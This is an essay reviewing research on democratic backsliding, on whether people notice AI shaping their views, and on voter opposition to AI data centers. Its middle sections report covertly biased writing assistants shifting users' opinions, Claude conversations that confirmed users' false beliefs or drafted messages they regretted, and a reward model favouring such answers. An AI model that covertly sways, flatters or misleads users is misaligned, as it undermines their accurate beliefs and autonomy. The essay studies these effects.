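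Agreement on a principle isn't enough to protect it. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton, 2022) describes a 1997 model by Weingast in which voters can restrain their leaders only if they agree on what their basic rights are and when a leader has violated them. It also cites 2019 research by Carey and colleagues, which found that Americans largely agreed on the importance of several democratic principles, but supporters of the two parties disagreed about when and where those principles were being violated.

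### Tolerating a breach or not seeing one

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, asked Americans to choose between two hypothetical candidates to measure how many votes a politician loses by taking an undemocratic position. The researchers' own account of the experiment, *When Trump stretches democratic norms, do voters care* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), explains that the groups they compared differed systematically only in whether one candidate had endorsed such a position. Any votes that candidate lost were therefore a penalty for endorsing it.

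An undemocratic candidate lost about 11.7 percent of his vote share. That could decide a close election, but most of his supporters stayed with him. People with strong party loyalties or strong views on policy punished undemocratic candidates less than moderates did, and the difference grew when the candidates proposed more extreme policies.

A voter who stayed with the undemocratic candidate may have disapproved of his undemocratic position but cared more about taxes. This would resemble the value-action gap of someone who worries about the climate but drives to work. Or she may not have recognized the position as undemocratic, in which case persuading her to value democracy more wouldn't change her vote. Her vote is the same either way, so we can't tell from votes alone which explanation is right.

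Graham and Svolik lean toward the first explanation, crediting voters with "a solid understanding of what democracy is and what it is not." Later work by Frederiksen, which Yeung (2025) summarizes in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, partly supports them. Frederiksen found that people can still tell that a politician is behaving undemocratically when they belong to his party or support his policies. But recognizing it often doesn't change their vote if the democratic alternative offers neither the party nor the policies they prefer.

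Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, found evidence for the second explanation. The study covered 22 democracies, according to DRG Links' *Trade-offs between democratic principles and instrumental gains*. People tended to see a politician's undemocratic behavior as democratic when it promoted a policy they wanted, and to see a politician who had followed the rules as undemocratic when they disliked the policy. On this account, people never have to choose between democracy and the policy they want, because they convince themselves that the two don't conflict.

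Surveys can't fully establish what people perceive, because someone may know that her party's leader has broken the rules but call what he did democratic to avoid admitting that she supports undemocratic behavior. Still, Krishnarajan's questions about perception are more direct evidence of it than a vote for a candidate.

Mistaking disliked policies for breaches of democracy also makes real breaches harder to recognize. If someone calls every law they dislike an attack on democracy, others will have good reason to ignore them when a real attack comes.

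### Erosion in steps

The candidates in Graham and Svolik's experiment took openly undemocratic positions, but elected leaders who want more power often begin with less obvious steps. Clayton gives the example of Hungary, where the government enlarged the supreme court, changed the rules for nominating judges, and then filled the new seats with loyalists. Any of these steps might look like ordinary administration to someone who didn't know what came next.

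Clayton tested this on 2,914 American adults in August 2022. One group read that a party in another state's legislature had passed a measure letting the legislature review the ballot count and accept or reject election results. Clayton calls this a "groundwork" action because it makes a later power grab possible. A second group read the same text and then read that the party lost its majority, claimed on very little evidence that the election was rigged, and voted to reject the result. A third group read about an action that posed no threat to democracy.

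| What people read about | Called it a threat to democracy | Supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless action | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| Groundwork | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| Groundwork followed by a power grab | 75.1% | About a third |

Even the harmless action looked like a threat to 43.8 percent, so the other figures need to be compared with that baseline. The groundwork raised the share by 21 points and the full power grab raised it by 31, so the first step alone had about two-thirds of the effect of the whole sequence. That is better than one might fear, but a quarter of those who saw the full power grab found no threat in it, though a party had thrown out an election it lost.

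Clayton also varied which party was responsible. Republicans were less likely to see a threat when their own party had acted, while Democrats saw about as much threat from either party. Both groups supported the action much more when their own party took it. Republicans therefore seem partly to have missed the breach, while Democrats seem more to have noticed it and tolerated it. This contrast may not be reliable, because in Clayton's second study Democrats' sense of threat also depended on the party. In that study, people saw less of a threat in the groundwork when politicians said it would strengthen democracy.

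Yeung tested whether the order of the steps matters. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about a hypothetical governor who shared their party and their views on four policies (independents got a governor of a randomly chosen party). He then took six actions, three months apart in the story. After each one, participants said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election.

Three of the groups saw the same six breaches of democratic principles, one from mildest to worst, one from worst to mildest, and one in a mixed order. Yeung had ranked the breaches by severity using an earlier survey. The mildest barred election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan nonprofits that help run elections, and the worst was a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission to give the governor's party more control over elections. A fourth group saw six controversial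 but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

When the governor began with the mildest breach, 30 percent of people voted to recall him right away, compared with 52 percent when he began with the worst. Over the whole experiment, people who saw the worst breach first were 32 percent more likely to vote for recall in any given period than people who saw the mildest first. But starting mildly only delayed the votes for recall. By the sixth breach, 18 to 19 percent of people had never voted to recall him, whatever the order.

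People may have noticed each early step and waited until the total became too much, so the delay doesn't prove that they overlooked any. In Yeung's earlier survey, people rated the mildest breach at 50 out of 100 for harm to democracy and the worst at 68. Suppose the ratings of the other four were evenly spaced between them, and a voter who notices every breach turns against the governor once the total passes 120. She does so after the second breach if the worst comes first (68 + 64 = 132), but only after the third if the mildest comes first (50 + 54 + 57 = 161). Yeung also suggests this explanation, along with the possibility that a shocking first act puts people on their guard.

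The governor also did not clearly fare better when the breaches escalated steadily than when they came in the mixed order, which began with the third-worst breach. Not starting with the worst breach may have mattered most.

A vote for recall doesn't always mean someone recognized a breach, either. Among people whose governor had done nothing undemocratic, 60 percent voted to recall him at least once. The breaches raised that share by about 21 points. Many of the recall votes may therefore have had little to do with democracy.

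Participants also had an easier task than real voters. They read neutral descriptions of six breaches in one sitting, with no ordinary news in between and no governor defending himself, and they could still recall him from office at the end. *Democratic Transgressions Embedded in Reality* similarly criticizes the field for mostly asking people about hypothetical acts by hypothetical politicians. In real life, noticing a few steps late can matter a great deal. Clayton describes a model by Luo and Przeworski in which the leader takes so many small steps that voters can no longer remove him by the time they realize what he is. But people sometimes act in time. Yeung notes that Polish voters failed to punish President Andrzej Duda in 2020, then turned out in record numbers to remove his party from government at the next parliamentary election.

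Neither Yeung's experiment nor Clayton's compares gradual erosion with sudden erosion, so neither shows whether small steps lead people to accept more than they otherwise would. Laboratory work on misconduct also left that question open. In Yeung's experiment, every group that saw breaches saw six separate ones, and nobody saw a governor do the same total damage at once. In Clayton's, the people who read about the power grab read about more harm as well as a later stage.

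If people have trouble seeing gradual erosion, explaining how it works might help. Orosz, Salamon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cracks in the System*, with 1,175 adults in Hungary. One group read testimonies about how authoritarian governments build power through small legal changes, loyal appointees and subtle fear. A second group read about signs that such governments are weakening, such as insiders defecting and people beginning to mock the leaders. A control group read about healthy competition. Everyone then rated statements in the style of an authoritarian leader, such as "Independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests."

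The lesson about gradual erosion barely helped, although the researchers expected it to work best. On a six-point scale of how authoritarian the statements sounded, the control group averaged 3.89 and the group that had learned about gradual erosion averaged 4.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that had read about weakening governments averaged 4.21, clearly above the control group. Orosz and colleagues suggest that Hungarians had already heard about erosion for more than a decade, so they learned little from the lesson.

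A lesson about the gradual loss of control over AI would be newer to most people. The Hungarian study also tested whether people recognized authoritarian statements, not whether they noticed slow changes in their own surroundings. Still, anyone planning to warn the public by explaining how gradual disempowerment works should test whether the explanation helps people recognize it.

### Agreeing on human control of AI

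A pollster could repeat Prothro and Grigg's exercise with questions about AI. After asking whether humans should stay in control, she could ask whether a city may let AI refuse housing applications if an official can reverse the decision later, or whether a company may let AI choose whom to lay off if a manager signs the list. The 8 in 10 would probably split over such cases, with some thinking the signature keeps a human in control and others thinking it is a formality.

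Krishnarajan's findings suggest that people's answers might also depend on whether they like the result. A researcher could describe the same benefits office, which uses an AI system, to everyone, tell half of them that it now approves more applications and the other half that it refuses more, and ask both whether officials are still in control. The refusal rate doesn't affect whether officials can correct the system, so if people who favor generous benefits said "yes" more often when approvals had gone up, they would be judging control by whether they liked the results. Such people could sincerely want human control and still fail to notice its loss as long as they liked the system's decisions.

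Democratic erosion is in some ways easier to recognize than a loss of control over AI would be. It usually has a visible leader, and an opposition party that wants his job has every reason to point out what he is doing. Yeung's participants could watch one governor do six things and infer his intentions. With AI, six different offices might each make one of the changes for a sensible reason, and there might be no bad intention to discover. Voters also couldn't undo all six changes by recalling one official.

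The opposition can warn the public about a leader, but his supporters expect accusations from rivals and can dismiss them. Party loyalty has so far been less of an obstacle to recognizing a loss of control over AI, but people can like what an AI system does for other reasons, such as getting an answer the same day.

The loss of control over AI could also have groundwork that does no immediate harm. Suppose the benefits office stops training new officials to decide cases without an AI draft. No claimant gets a worse decision that year, and the city saves money. The harm comes only if the drafts get worse and nobody is left who can do the work without them. Clayton's participants read about a measure that openly gave politicians power over election results. A line in a training budget is much harder to recognize as a threat, and no rival party is likely to campaign against it.

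## Do people notice when AI shapes their own decisions?

Many of the people who want humans to stay in control of AI also use it every day. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, of whom 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, and 27 percent used AI daily. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent didn't want AI involved at all. The respondents weren't a random sample, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but not by enough to explain the gap between how many people use AI and how many would let it make these decisions.

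The wish to keep AI out of decisions can grow as AI spreads. Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and about as many in the summer of 2023 (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025). Respondents chose among four levels of control, from humans deciding alone to AI deciding alone. The share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18 to 26 percent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent. Swiss news coverage of AI also grew sharply, so we can't tell whether people became warier from trying the tools or from reading about them.

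People can consistently use AI and worry about it. A man can ask a chatbot what his rash might be and still want a doctor to decide how to treat it. He chose to ask the chatbot and can ignore its answer, but he has no such choice if a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to treat first. Some people also don't choose to use AI, since 31 percent of employed adults told Rutgers that their job requires it. Daily users were about as likely to be worried about AI (48 percent) as adults in general (50 percent).

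People can make the same distinction within a single tool. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and edit files, for five everyday tasks. The students were happy to let it find a document or plan a schedule. When it emailed a professor, their trust fell to 3.10 out of 5 and their wish to approve its actions beforehand rose to 4.65. Some regretted letting it act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success.

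Those students noticed that the agent had gone too far because they could see what it did and knew what they would have permitted. When an AI system changes what someone thinks, she may not see the change or know whether she would have permitted it.

### Using AI without knowing it

People can more easily notice what AI does to them if they know they are using it. In late 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used a product containing AI in the past week. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36 percent said yes, 50 percent said no and 14 percent weren't sure. Gallup then asked about six common kinds of product that use AI, such as navigation apps, streaming services and online shops, and 99 percent had used at least one.

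Maese concludes that nearly two-thirds of Americans use AI without realizing it. Some of them may define AI more narrowly than Gallup, which defined it as computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Someone who looked up the weather on her phone could reasonably say that she hadn't used AI that week.

Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are a fairer test, because a machine that answers spoken questions is closer to what most people mean by AI. Of those who said they hadn't used AI, 35 percent had used a voice assistant that week, as had 47 percent of those who weren't sure and 71 percent of those who said they had used AI. The voice assistant users in these three groups made up about 17.5, 6.6 and 25.6 percent of all adults, respectively. So nearly half of the people who had used a voice assistant that week didn't say they had used AI, though people may have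 learned more since 2024.

Companies and governments could fix much of this by telling people when they use AI. About three-quarters of the Rutgers respondents want employers, companies and schools to tell people when AI evaluates them or makes decisions about them.

The Rutgers researchers also tested whether people understand AI, which is different from recognizing it. They asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 percent, about what someone would get by flipping a coin, although 59 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works. Daily users scored 49 percent, even though 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. Using AI may make people feel they understand it without teaching them much, or confident people may use it more.

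### Writing with a biased assistant

Even when people know they are using AI, they can be wrong about how it affects them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society in one group and that it is bad in the other.

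People who had an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the view its suggestions supported. Most didn't just accept the suggestions, and on average they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help. The assistant also affected their answers to a survey afterward. Of the people who had written alone, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant's suggestions had supported that view.

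Few people noticed that the assistant was biased, although 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Ten percent of people who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. Asked about its influence, 34 percent of those who agreed with it and about 20 percent of those who disagreed said it had inspired or changed their thinking.

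The answers about influence are weaker evidence than they look. If the assistant raised the share who liked social media by 10 percentage points, it may have changed the minds of only about one person in ten, and most people who denied being influenced could have been right. The researchers can't tell which people were wrong, because they don't know what each person would have thought after writing alone. The answers about balance are better evidence, since the assistant really was one-sided.

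It makes sense that people who agreed with the assistant were less likely to see its bias, since someone who thinks social media is good for society will find arguments for it reasonable. Krishnarajan found something similar in politics, where people were more likely to call a politician's undemocratic behavior democratic if they liked the policy it served. In the writing experiment, though, the researchers asked people only at the end what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant had affected those answers too. Some of the people who "agreed with the assistant" may have adopted its view while writing and then misremembered having held it before they started.

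Newer experiments by much of the same team avoided this problem. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two studies by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardized tests in education, some with an AI assistant that favored the tests. Those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of its suggestions shifted toward its position. Another group only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their views changed less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

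In the second study, the researchers asked people for their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking and genetically modified organisms weeks before the writing task. Again, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its position, while people who wrote alone didn't. The researchers could see the change because they had a record of each person's earlier opinions. Participants could have seen it too if they had remembered their earlier answers, but after several weeks they may well have forgotten them.

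According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced." Most also said it had not influenced their thinking.

Researchers don't yet know how the suggestions change people's minds. *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 study of writing with AI, says that earlier work left unclear how suggestions bring new ideas into a text. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or read their own essay and infer from it what they think. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterward. If people infer their opinions from their essays, they would have trouble noticing the influence by asking themselves whether they believe what they wrote, because the essay convinced them.

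The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the change lasts. The researchers also biased the assistants on purpose. An ordinary assistant might be less biased, or biased in different directions on different subjects.

### When warnings help

In the second of the newer studies, researchers told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterward. Neither message made their opinions shift less. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

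Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. Their participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system gave advice but kept making the same kind of mistake. After 60 samples the advice stopped, and participants diagnosed another 25 on their own so the researchers could see whether they kept making the AI's mistake.

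Some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, and others that it was right 80 percent of the time. These statements mean the same thing, but the first did more to stop people from following bad advice and picking up the AI's mistake. A general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also helped, but people who had the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who had worked alone from the start.

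The results probably differ because a warned participant could check the AI's diagnosis by looking at the cells again, while someone writing about the death penalty has nothing similar to look at. If so, a warning would help an official in the benefits office catch a wrong income figure, which he can compare with a pay slip. It would help him less with a judgment call, such as whether an applicant has a good enough reason for missing a deadline.

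A warning can also make people resist an AI system that is right. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had short conversations with people who held mistaken beliefs about economics, in which it argued for the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. People's resistance to an AI system therefore doesn't show that they have recognized harmful influence.

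Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. He can then compare them with what he thinks later, though this may not stop him from changing his mind. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, compared with 0.3 percent when it matched. Because they had answered first, they could at least see that they had changed their answer. Officials who record their own judgment before they see the AI's draft would also be able to see whether their judgment had changed.

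### Conversations with Claude

Ordinary users talk to AI for longer than people writing an essay for a researcher, and about matters that affect them more. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often the conversations could leave people less able to understand their situation or act on their own values.

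Sharma and McCain listed Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as their affiliation. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, came from outside Anthropic and also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the results, although several are unflattering to the company. The researchers published the instructions they used to classify conversations, but outsiders can't check the conversations themselves.

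Under their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her realizing it, into putting economic needs first even though she cares more about the forest. Or she might know what she thinks but ask the AI to write her public comment because she is short of time, and submit one that misstates her position.

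Losing a skill doesn't by itself count. Someone who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars still gets where she wants to go. Deferring to somebody else doesn't count either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to choices that go against one's values.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who has great influence over what patients believe about their health and which treatments they can get. A good doctor uses that influence in the patients' interest, and a conversation with high potential may likewise do no harm. The table gives the three forms and how often the researchers found signs that the harm had happened.

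| Form of potential | What the researchers looked for | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's false or doubtful beliefs | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | A user asks the AI for moral verdicts and accepts them | None found |
| Action distortion | A user leaves personal decisions or messages to the AI | 0.018% of conversations |

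One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe.

Severe potential of each form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common was reality distortion, at 0.076 percent, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like that. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

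With percentages this small, rating errors could greatly change the results. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the 1,100 cases. The study could also have missed real cases, since the first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The general finding that severe cases are rare but do happen is more reliable than the exact rate.

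### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues also looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three forms. The data include only people who chose to give feedback, and they rated the conversation without necessarily knowing how things would turn out. For example, someone who asks "am I wrong?" and hears that her partner is to blame may give a thumbs-up out of relief.

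High approval doesn't prove that people failed to notice the AI's influence, since some may knowingly prefer to hand over a decision. But it does mean that ratings are a poor way to detect the problem. Companies use ratings like these to train their models, so a company that relied on them could make the problem worse while its users seemed more satisfied. The researchers also tested a model that scores possible answers during training. Its makers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment.

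Some users regretted sending AI-written messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and later told the AI things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Others adopted conspiracy theories that the AI confirmed, and some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users still believed the theories.

People seem to recognize a bad message more easily than a false belief, partly because of how the researchers looked for harm. They treated regret as a sign that an action had gone against someone's values, so the people they found were bound to include many who regretted what they had done. For false beliefs, they required only that the person had acted on the belief. Some of the difference may still be real, because a message can get an angry reply, which is hard to miss.

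The same problem affects the value judgments, for which they found no actual harm. The study could detect that an AI had changed someone's values only if she realized it and came back to tell the AI. Sahoo argued that a change in people's preferences doesn't feel like a loss. If that is true, one would expect the study to find no such cases whether or not the AI had changed anyone's values.

The problem may be growing. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues say they don't know whether this happened because Claude changed, because people trusted it more, or because different people gave feedback.

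### From one person to an institution

A person can be free of situational disempowerment and still have no influence. Suppose the claimant in the benefits office knows that the income figure in her letter is wrong, knows what she wants, and writes an appeal in her own words, but nobody at the office can correct the mistake anymore. Her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values, but she can't change the outcome. Conversely, a man who sends his girlfriend a breakup message written by AI may live in a city where officials check every case properly. Sharma and colleagues consider the loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes more permanent and pervasive than the kind they measured.

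AI's influence on individual decisions could contribute to a wider loss of control. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, even if what they produce fits human values less well. A shared assistant could also shift a whole institution's decisions. If 1,000 city officials review applications on their own, some are too strict and others too lenient, and much of this averages out. If they all use an assistant that leans toward refusal, its influence doesn't average out, and each official may think he reached his own conclusion.

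Still, the writing experiments can't show whether people would notice that an institution was no longer accountable to them. A woman would have to know what she would have thought about the death penalty without an assistant to notice that it had changed her opinion. But she can check whether the benefits office can still correct a mistake by reporting one, though the result would show only how it handled her own case.

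## Which harms from AI have people organized against?

On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC in which the industry lost every contest but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

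This is some of the strongest evidence that worry about AI can become concrete opposition, provided that the worry caused the opposition. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two losses for the opponents, and the measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. The places that voted also weren't a random sample of American towns, since a measure reaches the ballot only where somebody has worked to put it there.

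### The exit polls

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76 percent of voters in NBC News' national exit poll would oppose a new data center in their community. Data centers were "crucial" to the vote for Congress for 23 percent and a "major" factor for another 33 percent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports national exit poll results, without exact percentages: AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and big majorities opposed having one nearby.

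That agreement probably isn't independent confirmation, because NBC and CBS most likely both used data from the research company SSRS. SSRS surveyed more than 79,000 voters for a group of news organizations, according to Estado de Minas' *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026). All these figures are also early, and the pollsters expected to update them.

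Voters could name as many major factors as they liked. Ninety percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and CBS News (2026) reports about the same share for the cost of living, compared with 56 percent for data centers.

Exit poll respondents also chose the single most important issue. Portfolio's *Egyértelmű, miért bukott ekkorát Trump* (2026) lists their answers as the economy (39 percent), democracy (32), immigration (14), health care (8), foreign policy (4) and crime (3). These add up to 100, so AI was almost certainly not an option, and voters who cared most about it had to pick something else. An October NBC News poll, discussed in Reason, gives a better idea of how many such voters there were. Only 3 percent named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, though that is more than the 1 percent in Gallup's unprompted series.

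A Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election fell between these extremes, with 42 percent of registered voters saying that limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026).

It is less clear that data centers changed who won. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents still leaned Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason, which argues that the issue no longer set the candidates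 apart because many Republicans had also turned against data centers. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans, according to CBS News.

### What the opponents object to

Opposition to data centers grew quickly. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports the share of registered voters who opposed building them at each of three distances from where the voters were.

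| Survey | Across the United States | In their local area | Near their own home |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| December 2025 | 42% | 52% | 64% |
| April 2026 | 53% | 65% | 73–74% |

Opposition to building data centers anywhere in the country rose by 39 points, about as much as opposition to building them locally. People have always been less willing to live beside a data center than to have one elsewhere in the country, but that preference can't fully explain the rise. Electricity prices might explain the rest, because people who live far from any data center still pay for power. In the December survey, 65 percent were very concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices.

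In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 65 percent of adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 24 percent supported one. The poll offered opponents three reasons and let them choose more than one. Electricity costs were chosen by 72 percent, water use by 64 percent and noise by 41 percent. Fear of AI wasn't an option.

The August survey let people answer in their own words, and the results were quite different. Twenty-eight percent mentioned harm to the environment, including water, and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including noise. Only 10 percent singled out utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment."

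Concern about electricity costs probably didn't fall from 72 to 10 percent between March and August. The lack of a prompt can explain much of the drop, as it did with Gallup's open question. The 13 percent who mainly cited distrust of AI are a share of "respondents", which could mean everyone surveyed or only the opponents of data centers. The four kinds of reason add up to 66 percent, close to the 65 percent of the sample who opposed data centers, which suggests that it means everyone. Distrust of AI would then be the main reason for about one opponent in five, or about one in eight if "respondents" means only opponents.

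People can also be wrong about what is raising their bills. One respondent in August said that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data center opened. That may be true, but US fuel prices have also surged since the war with Iran began in February, and a household can't easily tell how much each has added to its bill. Whether or not the data center is responsible, people can easily blame it because it is a large new building they can see.

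### Whether fear of AI predicts opposition

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) has some of the best evidence on why people oppose data centers, because it tracks views of both AI and data centers. The share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. (The first figure is well below the 65 percent Quinnipiac found at about the same time, probably because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed them, and 30 percent did.) Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the United States over the next 10 years fell from 42 to 39 percent, which could be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also barely changed.

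So growing pessimism about AI didn't cause the rise in opposition, though existing pessimism could have made people readier to object once they learned about data centers.

Annenberg's comparison of heavy AI users with nonusers also counts against this. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of the heaviest users. If expecting AI to harm the country were what made people oppose data centers, the heaviest users should be much less opposed than nonusers.

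In its April 2026 survey of 2,702 voters, Change Research tested whether mentioning AI affected opposition to data centers. One version of the question said that data centers power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", and the other described them without mentioning AI. Opposition to building them nationally was 55 percent when AI was mentioned and 51 percent when it wasn't, while opposition to building them locally or near people's homes was almost the same in both versions. If each version went to half of the voters, a 4-point difference is about the largest that chance would often produce. Many people already knew what data centers were for by then, so they may have been thinking of AI whichever version they read.

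CBS News' exit poll is evidence to the contrary. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But this correlation may have other causes. Democrats, for example, are more likely than Republicans both to want AI regulated and to oppose data centers, and someone who distrusts large technology companies may dislike both their AI and their data centers.

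Fear of AI seems to be a minor motive for most opponents, though a real one for a minority. Even that minority may not fear losing control. When Annenberg asked about AI's expected effects in 13 areas, people were most negative about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. The effectiveness of government services was among the areas they were least negative about, although people could lose influence without noticing in an office like the invented benefits office.

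### A site, a date and an official who can say no

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Nearby residents who had paid little attention to the plant began to organize against it. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied them in *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island* (1981).

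Many sociologists at the time thought that people always have plenty of grievances, and that a movement forms when somebody has the money, time and organization to build one. Walsh argued that this underrates what he called *suddenly imposed grievances*. Residents around Three Mile Island had about as much money and free time in April 1979 as in February, but the accident in March had given them a reason to organize. Walsh still thought resources mattered, since people who already belong to a group or know an experienced campaigner can organize faster.

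A proposed data center is much less frightening than a meltdown, but it also arrives suddenly. Its opponents have an advantage over neighbors of an existing plant, because they know where the building would go and when officials will decide on it, and those officials can refuse. The people of Freetown had much less chance to stop their pollution, which came slowly from plants that were already running.

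In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3–2 to sell a developer 290 acres outside Tucson for a group of data centers called Project Blue. The developer wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the project could use the city's water system. Residents objected to how much water and electricity the data centers would need in a desert, and to how much officials had kept secret. They filled public meetings, and on August 6, about seven weeks after the county's vote, the city council unanimously rejected the project. But the council could refuse only annexation and city water, and the developer then pursued a design for the same land that wouldn't need city water for cooling.

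The fight over data centers in Texas was statewide. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". After opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium, and won the election. Public Citizen could catch the state breaking its promise because outsiders can look for permits, but no similar document shows when officials have stopped checking an AI system's drafts.

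People have also organized against AI without a building to oppose. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike, mainly over pay, and won a contract that also limits how studios can use AI in writing scripts. They too had a date to organize around, when their old contract expired, and employers who could agree to a demand. The writers also objected to something closer to gradual disempowerment, since they didn't want studios to be able to do without them.

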